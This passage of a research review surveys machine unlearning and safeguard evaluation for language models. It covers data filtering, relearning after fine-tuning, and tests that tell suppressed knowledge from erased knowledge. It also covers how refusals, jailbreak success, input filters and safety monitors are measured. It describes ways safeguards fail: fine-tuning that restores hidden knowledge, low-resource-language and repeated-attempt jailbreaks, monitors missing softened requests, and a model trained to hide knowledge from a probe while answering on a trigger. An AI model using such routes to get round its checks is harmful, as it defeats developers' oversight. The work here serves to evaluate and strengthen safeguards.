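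The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On hazardous biology, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing four options. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training withstood.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text is an especially useful comparison because it could hardly teach hazardous biology. It quickly undid circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting) but didn't raise the filtered models' scores, which suggests that those models had nothing comparable to recover.

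O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous facts supplied in the prompt.

Filtering may not work for behaviour either. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, than for tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on particular facts.

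In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and passages from the training data, whereas a document filter has to keep or discard a whole text. Their method might remove a mention of food poisoning from an article about indoor farming and keep the rest. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and tried to filter it out while preserving biology in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

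The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as models grew. Restoring medical ability by fine-tuning took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. The advantage for document filtering is far smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found, although the two studies used different subjects, models and comparison methods.

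A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained models to decline medical questions. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed declined new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. They think it learned to distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. The document-filtered model did much worse and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

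Filtering in practice can be much less specific. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and unnecessary personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training.

### Missing information and fast relearning

A model can lack information and still learn it quickly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove this with a very small example. A model receives *x*, which is either 1 or −1, and should return the same number. Its output is *ax*, and its developer releases it with *a* = 0. It therefore returns 0 every time and reveals nothing about the right answer. Its loss in further training is

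*L* = ½(*a* − 1)².

The gradient at *a* = 0 is −1, so a single relearning step of size 1 changes *a* to 1 and makes every answer correct, even though the mutual information was zero.

This doesn't undermine Deeb and Roger's test. In the example, the training data follow a rule that covers every case, but no rule connects other people's birthplaces with Velden's. If a model has truly lost an arbitrary fact, training on other facts can't restore it. However, a model with the right background may need only a few examples to acquire a skill.

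Rosati and colleagues also re-examined the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rewrote the weights in a mathematically equivalent form, which left each model's outputs unchanged but altered how fast it learned. After 293 training updates, a rewritten filtered model scored 69.3 per cent on the training questions, compared with 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered model as released. A different rewrite made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to fine-tuning once an evaluation accounts for such rewrites.

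The results don't fully support that conclusion. On questions held out from training, the rewritten filtered model scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered one 60. A gap therefore remained, although three runs of each are too few to measure it precisely. The runs were also much shorter than the original study's 10,000 steps. Still, relearning speed clearly depends on more than whether the information is present.

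Even the held-out scores may reflect more than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46 per cent of WMDP's biology questions right, and training on such questions could teach a model to pick the longest option. This could have inflated Deeb and Roger's recovery rate on WMDP, but it can't explain their result for historical events, where every option is a year.

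### Confining the knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering depends on labels, which are often wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but that only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. The paper proposes training on all the data instead and directing the unwanted knowledge into parameters that the developer can later delete.

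The developer reserves a small part of each layer's parameters for the forget set. When the model trains on text labelled as forget-set material, only the reserved parameters change. When it trains on text labelled as safe, those parameters are switched off, so the model learns to work without them. Training on unlabelled text can change any parameter. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

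The method can tolerate missed documents because, once the reserved parameters specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes them too. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the material to remove. In one run they left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is equivalent to learning from less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text, whereas ordinary filtering would have let the model learn from all of it.

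In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text it took to match an unfiltered model on biology. It took 13 million tokens with RMU and 92 million with their method. Filtering out biology articles raised the number to 85 million, and also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science raised it to 92 million. Their method needed about 5 to 6 per cent more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

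These models are too small for tests such as WMDP, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. Results on much larger models could differ. If the method works on them, one training run would produce two models, and a developer could keep the complete one for vetted users such as medical researchers.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment suggests distillation as a remedy for models that have already learned the content. A new model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher has been made to withhold something, its outputs should contain little of it for the student to copy.

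One experiment applied gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model maximally uncertain, then distilled the resulting teacher into a student with random weights. The students relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. In arithmetic, RMU left the teacher worse at addition and subtraction than the best method did, and better at multiplication and division, which it was meant to forget. Its student was also less resistant to relearning. A student might likewise inherit a fact that its teacher still gives in another language, if the training text includes that language.

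Training a student from nothing is expensive, so a variant called UNDO damages the unlearned model only partly and then repairs it by distillation:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβ*N*.

θ is the unlearned model's weights, *N* is random noise, and β sets the amount of noise. The main control is α, which runs from 0 for no damage to 1 for a complete replacement of the old weights. More damage makes relearning slower and the repair more costly. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing and labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

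Results were weaker on WMDP with Gemma 2 2B, a model that Lee and colleagues had not trained. UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly 5 per cent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they used too little text to repair the model, about 0.015 per cent of the amount in its original training. Large developers could afford to use much more, and many already distil their models to make them cheaper to run.

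### When does inaccessible content count as erased?

Researchers disagree about whether a developer needs any of these remedies when no prompt retrieves the content. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) calls knowledge "concealed" if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back and "erased" if none can. By this standard, RMU and NPO erase knowledge. Dingeto also probed the models' activations and found that, after RMU, a Gemma model recognised correct answers hardly more often than it did for questions it had never been able to answer. Dingeto doesn't dispute that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge.

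The definition makes sense for a hosted model, whose users can only send prompts. Deeb and Roger accept that safety doesn't strictly require removal, but they argue that nobody can try every prompt, so developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists them. Li, Han and colleagues' human testers recovered biology knowledge from an RMU model through conversation alone, so by Dingeto's own standard the knowledge was only concealed. Deeb and Roger add that probes can miss knowledge that people can still extract from RMU models, so a probe that finds nothing doesn't prove the knowledge is gone.

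Preventing prompts from retrieving a fact is not enough once outsiders can fine-tune the model, whether the developer released the weights or someone stole them. A company might truthfully tell Velden that no user of its chatbot can obtain her birthplace, Porto. But if it later released the weights, and training on other people's birthplaces made the model answer "Porto" again, the company could not truthfully claim to have erased the fact from the model.

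## How an evaluation can tell suppression from removal

If an evaluator fails to recover a fact from a model, the fact may be gone or the test may be too weak. The evaluator can find out which by trying the test on models whose contents are known.

### Three models with known contents

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built such models from 156 invented people, each born in one of twelve cities. The facts resemble Mara Velden's birthplace, except that every city is a single token. Kaleem chose 48 people for the model to forget and 60 for it to retain. The other 48 were controls that no model ever learned about. Kaleem then made three versions of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base:

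- a present model, which learned about the people to forget and the people to retain;
- an absent model, trained in the same way but without the people to forget, which serves as the never-taught reference;
- a suppressed model, made by applying NPO to the present model with its lower layers frozen.

A language model processes text one layer at a time, so the frozen lower layers compute exactly what they did before unlearning. They still encode the birth cities, however well the upper layers suppress them in the output.

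Kaleem compared the unlearned models at similar levels of forgetting and damage. Each model could answer at most 15 per cent of the forget questions correctly and had to keep at least 80 per cent of the present model's accuracy on questions about retained people. The unlearned model's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could be at most 1.2 times the present model's.

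The results are AUROCs, which compare each model's scores on a test with those of the absent model. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the test can't distinguish the two, 1 means that the model always scores higher than the absent model, and 0 means that it always scores lower. The suppressed models had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.55 on plain questions and between 0.51 and 0.58 on paraphrases. An evaluator who only asked questions would have concluded that the suppressed models had never learned the facts.

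Three other tests did detect the hidden facts. The first used linear probes to read the city from the activations, and tested them only on people whose prompts were not used to train the probe. The second, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to a middle layer to estimate what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the third, relearning, Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half, much as Deeb and Roger did. The table gives the AUROC scores for the suppressed models and for ordinary unlearning in which every layer could change.

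| Test | Suppressed models | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

### When the tests disagree

All three tests worked on the suppressed models, but they gave conflicting results for NPO and RMU. Probes found almost no more in the NPO and RMU models than in a model that had never learned the facts, yet the NPO and RMU models relearned the facts faster. Kaleem suggests that the weights may stay close to their earlier values, which makes relearning easy even when a simple probe can no longer read the fact from the activations.

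The disagreement is clearest for RMU, and it fits the recovery that Deeb and Roger, and Che and colleagues, found after RMU in a much larger model. It is weaker for NPO on Qwen3, where the AUROC of 0.58 to 0.61 is hardly higher than the 0.58 that counted as no difference on paraphrases. With only 48 people, chance can easily move an AUROC by 0.1. Kaleem adds that these models gained 70 to 84 per cent as much as the present model, but the present model had almost no room to improve because it already answered every forget question correctly.

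The study has other limits. The models have 124 million and 596 million parameters, and each fact is a single token, so the results may not hold for larger models or longer answers. NPO met the perplexity limit on Qwen3 in only one of three runs, and Kaleem relaxed the limit for the other two. RMU only just met it, and gradient difference never did. The suppressed models also cover only one way of hiding a fact, which is to leave it in lower layers that the training didn't change. The probes worked there, but they may not detect facts hidden in other ways, and the RMU results suggest that they can miss some.

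Known cases can also expose a bad test. Kaleem had earlier counted forgetting as specific if activations moved at least 1.5 times as far for forgotten people as for controls. On GPT-2, this rule rejected a method that provably removes all linear information about the city, and on Qwen3 it accepted a suppressed model whose lower 27 layers were unchanged.

### Over-suppression

A model that never learned where someone was born should not consistently rank the true city below the others. Every unlearned model in Kaleem's study ranked it lower, which is called over-suppression. Kaleem measured over-suppression in nats, the units of a natural logarithm, where each nat of difference changes the probability by a factor of about 2.7.

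The absent models gave the true city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats on GPT-2 and −11.4 on Qwen3. The table shows how much lower that log-probability was in some of the unlearned models. The drop for control people measures general damage, because no model had learned about them.

| Model | Drop for control people | Further drop for forgotten people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed | 14.1 | 22.7 | 36.8 |
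| GPT-2, NPO | 15.9 | 7.8 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3, suppressed | 20.6 | 38.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 10.0 | 13.2 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

General damage accounts for two-thirds of the drop after NPO on GPT-2, so an evaluator who had not also tested the model on control people would have overestimated the specific effect about threefold. But the drop beyond general damage was clearly above zero in every case. Even the 6.7 nats for RMU make the true city about 800 times less probable than general damage alone would.

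Over-suppression shows that a model differs from one that never learned the fact, but not that the model still holds the fact. Training could have erased the fact and also taught the model to avoid the answer. Over-suppression may still be a privacy problem, because someone who could see the probabilities of all twelve cities might pick out the true one by its unusually low probability, though Kaleem did not test this.

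Residual access barely changes with over-suppression because it compares probabilities rather than log-probabilities. If the never-taught reference gives the true city a probability of 0.0001, the score can't fall much below zero, whether the unlearned model's log-probability for that city is 10 or 60 nats lower than the reference's.

Kaleem cites Yang and Yeung's *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) as having found the same gap, about 2.8 nats below the never-learned level, but the figure shows the opposite because it measures loss, which falls as the correct answer becomes more probable. The paper examined unlearned models that closely matched a never-taught reference on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, their loss for the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, which makes the correct answers about 17 times as probable, so the models had kept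 knowledge that tests on the trained wordings did not reveal.

Another of their results supports Kaleem. Gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on forgotten facts far above the reference's level. The same kind of training can also leave knowledge of those facts in place. When Yang and Yeung tested methods that train on particular wordings, including these two, between 77 and 87 per cent of the resulting models still showed knowledge of the forgotten facts in new wordings.

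Matching the reference's probabilities would not prove removal either. Yang and Yeung took models that knew the facts and subtracted a fixed amount from the correct answers' scores. In 12 of 45 cases, this happened to bring the answers' probabilities close enough to the reference's to pass every test of the outputs, although the knowledge was intact. They note that such a model would relearn the facts instantly.

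### Reading what a model recognises

Dingeto borrows a method from forensic psychology, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to it. The version for language models uses multiple-choice questions that the model can answer. It computes a direction in activation space,

*w* = average of (*x*_correct − mean of *x*_wrong),

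where *x* is the activations at the end of an answer option and the average runs over the questions. For a new question, the option whose activations point furthest along *w* is the one the model seems to recognise as correct.

The readout worked well on models that were hiding answers. When eight models followed instructions to answer falsely, it found the correct option 70 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 40 per cent for questions the models couldn't answer. It did so 93 per cent of the time for a model that answers properly only when given a password and 90 per cent for one with circuit breaking. Adding the direction to a wrong option made Gemma 2 choose that option 18.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions. The model therefore seems to use this information when it answers.

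After RMU, recognition in Gemma 2 fell from 85 to 39 per cent, which Dingeto counts as erasure. Kaleem's probes also found almost nothing after RMU, but the probed model relearned quickly, so Kaleem doesn't take the probe result as proof of removal.

One of Dingeto's own experiments supports Kaleem's more cautious reading. Dingeto trained a model to hide its knowledge from the readout. Recognition fell to the level seen for questions the model didn't know, but the model still answered 71 per cent of questions correctly when given a trigger. A missing signal is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks an answer, though a strong signal is good evidence that it has one.

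Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, test for knowledge of a whole subject. They take many questions about a subject such as Harry Potter, replace the identifying names in each, and subtract the model's activations for the altered question from those for the original. The differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

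Questions about TOFU's invented authors scored 0.69 higher on average than questions about Harry Potter, on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (scattered), and the two sets were clearly separated in all ten models tested. After gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B's answers no longer shared any words with the correct ones, but the geometry had hardly changed. RMU changed the geometry more but did not erase it.

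That seems to conflict with the other two studies, where RMU left almost no readable trace of the answer in most tests, but the studies may be measuring different things. A model could still recognise Harry Potter as a familiar subject without any particular fact about him being readable from its activations. Comparing a famous character with invented authors can't show whether such facts remain readable or the model only recognises the subject.

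Peleg and colleagues write that there is no true reference model that was never taught the subject, because training a large model without it costs too much. Kaleem avoids this problem by adding invented facts to small models, but this is less realistic than testing knowledge from pretraining. Researchers could try the geometry test on Kaleem's suppressed models, which certainly still contain the facts, to see whether it detects them.

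The geometry also doesn't provide a simple safety score. After unlearning, models with more scattered activations were harder to lead into recalling the subject by putting worked examples in the prompt. But by related measures, models with more scatter were more vulnerable to adversarial text found by automated search and to direct changes to their activations. A developer who increased the scatter might therefore protect the model against one way of recovering the content and expose it to another.

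### Did the model refuse, or fail to help?

A more basic problem is deciding what counts as a refusal. Many studies search replies for stock phrases. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) compared this method with the verdicts of two other language models that read each reply. The phrase search counted 32.8 per cent of GPT-5 mini's replies as refusals, while the judges counted 20.9 per cent. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Claude Opus 5 refuses in more conversational language, so the search found only 7.0 per cent, compared with the judges' 11.5 per cent. The search made GPT-5 mini look nearly five times as likely to refuse as Opus 5, when the judges' figures put it at less than twice as likely.

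The error can be much larger for translated requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into four low-resource languages and tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Attack success was 96.0 per cent when they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7 per cent when a judge checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. Of 50 replies they read from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. This casts doubt on any translation study that scored replies by checking for refusal phrases, but not on Yong and colleagues' results for GPT-4, since they sorted the replies by hand.

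Judges also need checking, since *MT-JailBench* found that they disagree about partial success. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a phrase search and a guard model disagreed on about a tenth of 91,090 replies. In 92 per cent of those cases, the reply contained no refusal phrase but the guard rated it safe. A judge may also decline to grade a harmful reply. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that counting such cases as safe would have lowered the measured attack success by 7 to 9 points. When Jordan labelled 100 replies by hand, the judges' agreed verdicts were right for 91 per cent of them, and most errors were answers the judges had called refusals.

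The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success (*p*), 90 attempts have a 60 per cent chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times. The model had answered none of them on a single attempt, but over 100 attempts the judge found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. Evaluators should therefore compare an attack that uses many attempts with unchanged requests repeated just as often. Otherwise, they may credit the attack's rewording with successes that came from repetition.

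### Which part of the system stopped the request?

A hosted system can stop a request at an input filter, in the model's reply or at an output filter. An evaluator who combines these in one refusal rate can draw the wrong conclusion about the model. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to Opus 5. Anthropic's input classifier blocked 794 of them, and the model itself refused 790. Of the blocked prompts, 517 came from sets labelled harmless. On one set of harmless but alarming prompts, the classifier accounted for 73.7 per cent of all refusals, so retraining the model could have removed only about a quarter of them. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no input blocks.

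In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) show how to report the parts of a combined system separately. They paired a small Qwen model with an external filter that blocked the most suspicious prompts and checked the answers to borderline ones. Their table counts the prompts by outcome.

| Prompts | Blocked before the model | Refused by the model | Answer blocked | Answered |
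|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, harmful | 510 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| XSTest, harmful | 151 | 7 | 5 | 37 |
| XSTest, harmless | 1 | 3 | 6 | 240 |

The filter stopped nearly all of the openly harmful requests in AdvBench, but a much smaller share of those in XSTest. The check on answers blocked six harmless replies and only seven replies to harmful prompts. The model's refusal counts again depend on a phrase search, which wrongly labelled an answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

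Counting what a filter blocks doesn't show how much protection it adds, because the model might have refused the same requests anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, keeping the aim the same. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the most indirect. Seven monitors also became less likely to flag a request as its wording softened. Of 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered when softer, the best monitor missed 153 and the worst missed 321.

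If a filter and a model each missed 10 per cent of harmful requests, 1 per cent would get past both if their misses were independent, but 10 per cent would if they missed the same requests. An evaluator should therefore find the harmful requests that the model answers without the filter, then measure how many of those the filter stops.

### A worked test on harmless facts

An evaluator can test for all of this with harmless facts instead of hazardous material. Harmless facts are also easier to score, because a reply either names the right city or doesn't, regardless of how it begins.

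Suppose an evaluator invents 300 people, each with a birth city. The safeguard has to protect 100 of the cities, the model should keep another 100, and no model learns the last 100. To make the unguarded model, the evaluator teaches a small open model the first two groups, using several wordings and giving some of the facts in French as well as English. The never-taught reference starts from the same open model and learns only the second group. The evaluator should train this reference several times, because Yang and Yeung found that retraining could move a reference's loss on a single fact by about 0.9 nats, and by 2.9 in one model family.

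The evaluator next applies refusal training or unlearning to the unguarded model, using English questions in a few wordings. The evaluator then asks every model about the protected cities in five ways: the trained wordings, new wordings, French, multiple choice with four options, and a chain of smaller questions. A chain counts as a success if its answers together identify the city. The evaluator also asks harmless look-alikes, which are the trained questions applied to people the model should remember, and unrelated questions to check for general damage.

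All the numbers in this table are invented. Apart from the two rows for access, they show the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Test | Unguarded | Never taught | Request-keyed | Content-keyed | Generally damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained wordings | 98 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| New wordings | 96 | 8 | 30 | 8 | 10 |
| French | 90 | 8 | 74 | 9 | 8 |
| Four options | 97 | 25 | 61 | 26 | 27 |
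| Smaller questions | 80 | 5 | 65 | 8 | 5 |
| Access left, mean | 100 | 0 | 46 | 1 | 1 |
| Access left, worst case | 100 | 0 | 80 | 4 | 3 |
| Harmless look-alikes | 97 | 97 | 58 | 95 | 31 |
| Unrelated questions | 90 | 90 | 89 | 89 | 40 |

Access left is the residual-access formula applied to these success rates. In French, the request-keyed model retains (74 − 8)/(90 − 8), or 80 per cent. The content-keyed model's 26 per cent on the four-option questions is higher than its other scores but does not suggest a leak, because the never-taught reference gets 25 per cent by guessing.

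All three guarded models look safe on the trained wordings. The request-keyed model fails to withhold the cities when the questions take other forms, especially French and chains of smaller questions. It also fails many look-alikes, as expected of a model that reacts to the wording of birthplace questions. The damaged model withholds the cities as reliably as the content-keyed model does, and only the questions about other things show that it has lost much of its knowledge.

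The worst case partly reflects luck, because it is the highest of several uncertain figures. The content-keyed model's 4 per cent comes from 8 correct answers in 100, compared with the reference's 5, and chance could easily produce that difference. The evaluator should therefore repeat the worst form with fresh questions. Yang and Yeung set aside some wordings for this kind of check and used them only once, so nobody could adjust a method to fit them.

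An evaluation that allows repeated attempts must also compare the results with the reference. A model that guesses correctly 8 per cent of the time has a 57 per cent chance of naming the right city at least once in ten tries. The user learns little from this because they cannot tell which guess is right.

The thresholds for passing should also come from the reference. When Yang and Yeung set fixed limits in advance, the never-taught reference passed all of them in only 1 of 45 cases. They also found that the reference can answer some of TOFU's questions fairly well because the retained material makes the answers easy to infer.

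*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model should pass only if every tested route to the content stays under its limit and the model's other abilities remain good enough. Under this rule, an untested route leaves the claim unsupported, so the evaluator couldn't say that the content-keyed model protects the cities in Hindi without testing it in Hindi.

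None of these questions shows whether the content-keyed model has lost the cities or still stores them and suppresses them. To find out, the evaluator fine-tunes it on 50 of the protected people and asks about the other 50. Suppose the never-taught reference rises from 8 to 10 per cent after the same training. If the content-keyed model rises to 85 per cent, it was suppressing the facts. If it rises only to 11 per cent, the test has found no suppressed facts. Including a model with frozen lower layers, like Kaleem's, would show whether the test can detect hidden facts. The evaluator should also compare the content-keyed model's log-probabilities for the correct cities with the reference's, to check for over-suppression.

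A pass would still be weaker evidence than a failure, because facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. A developer could address this by including the invented people in the pretraining data of a small model and training the reference model from scratch without the protected ones.
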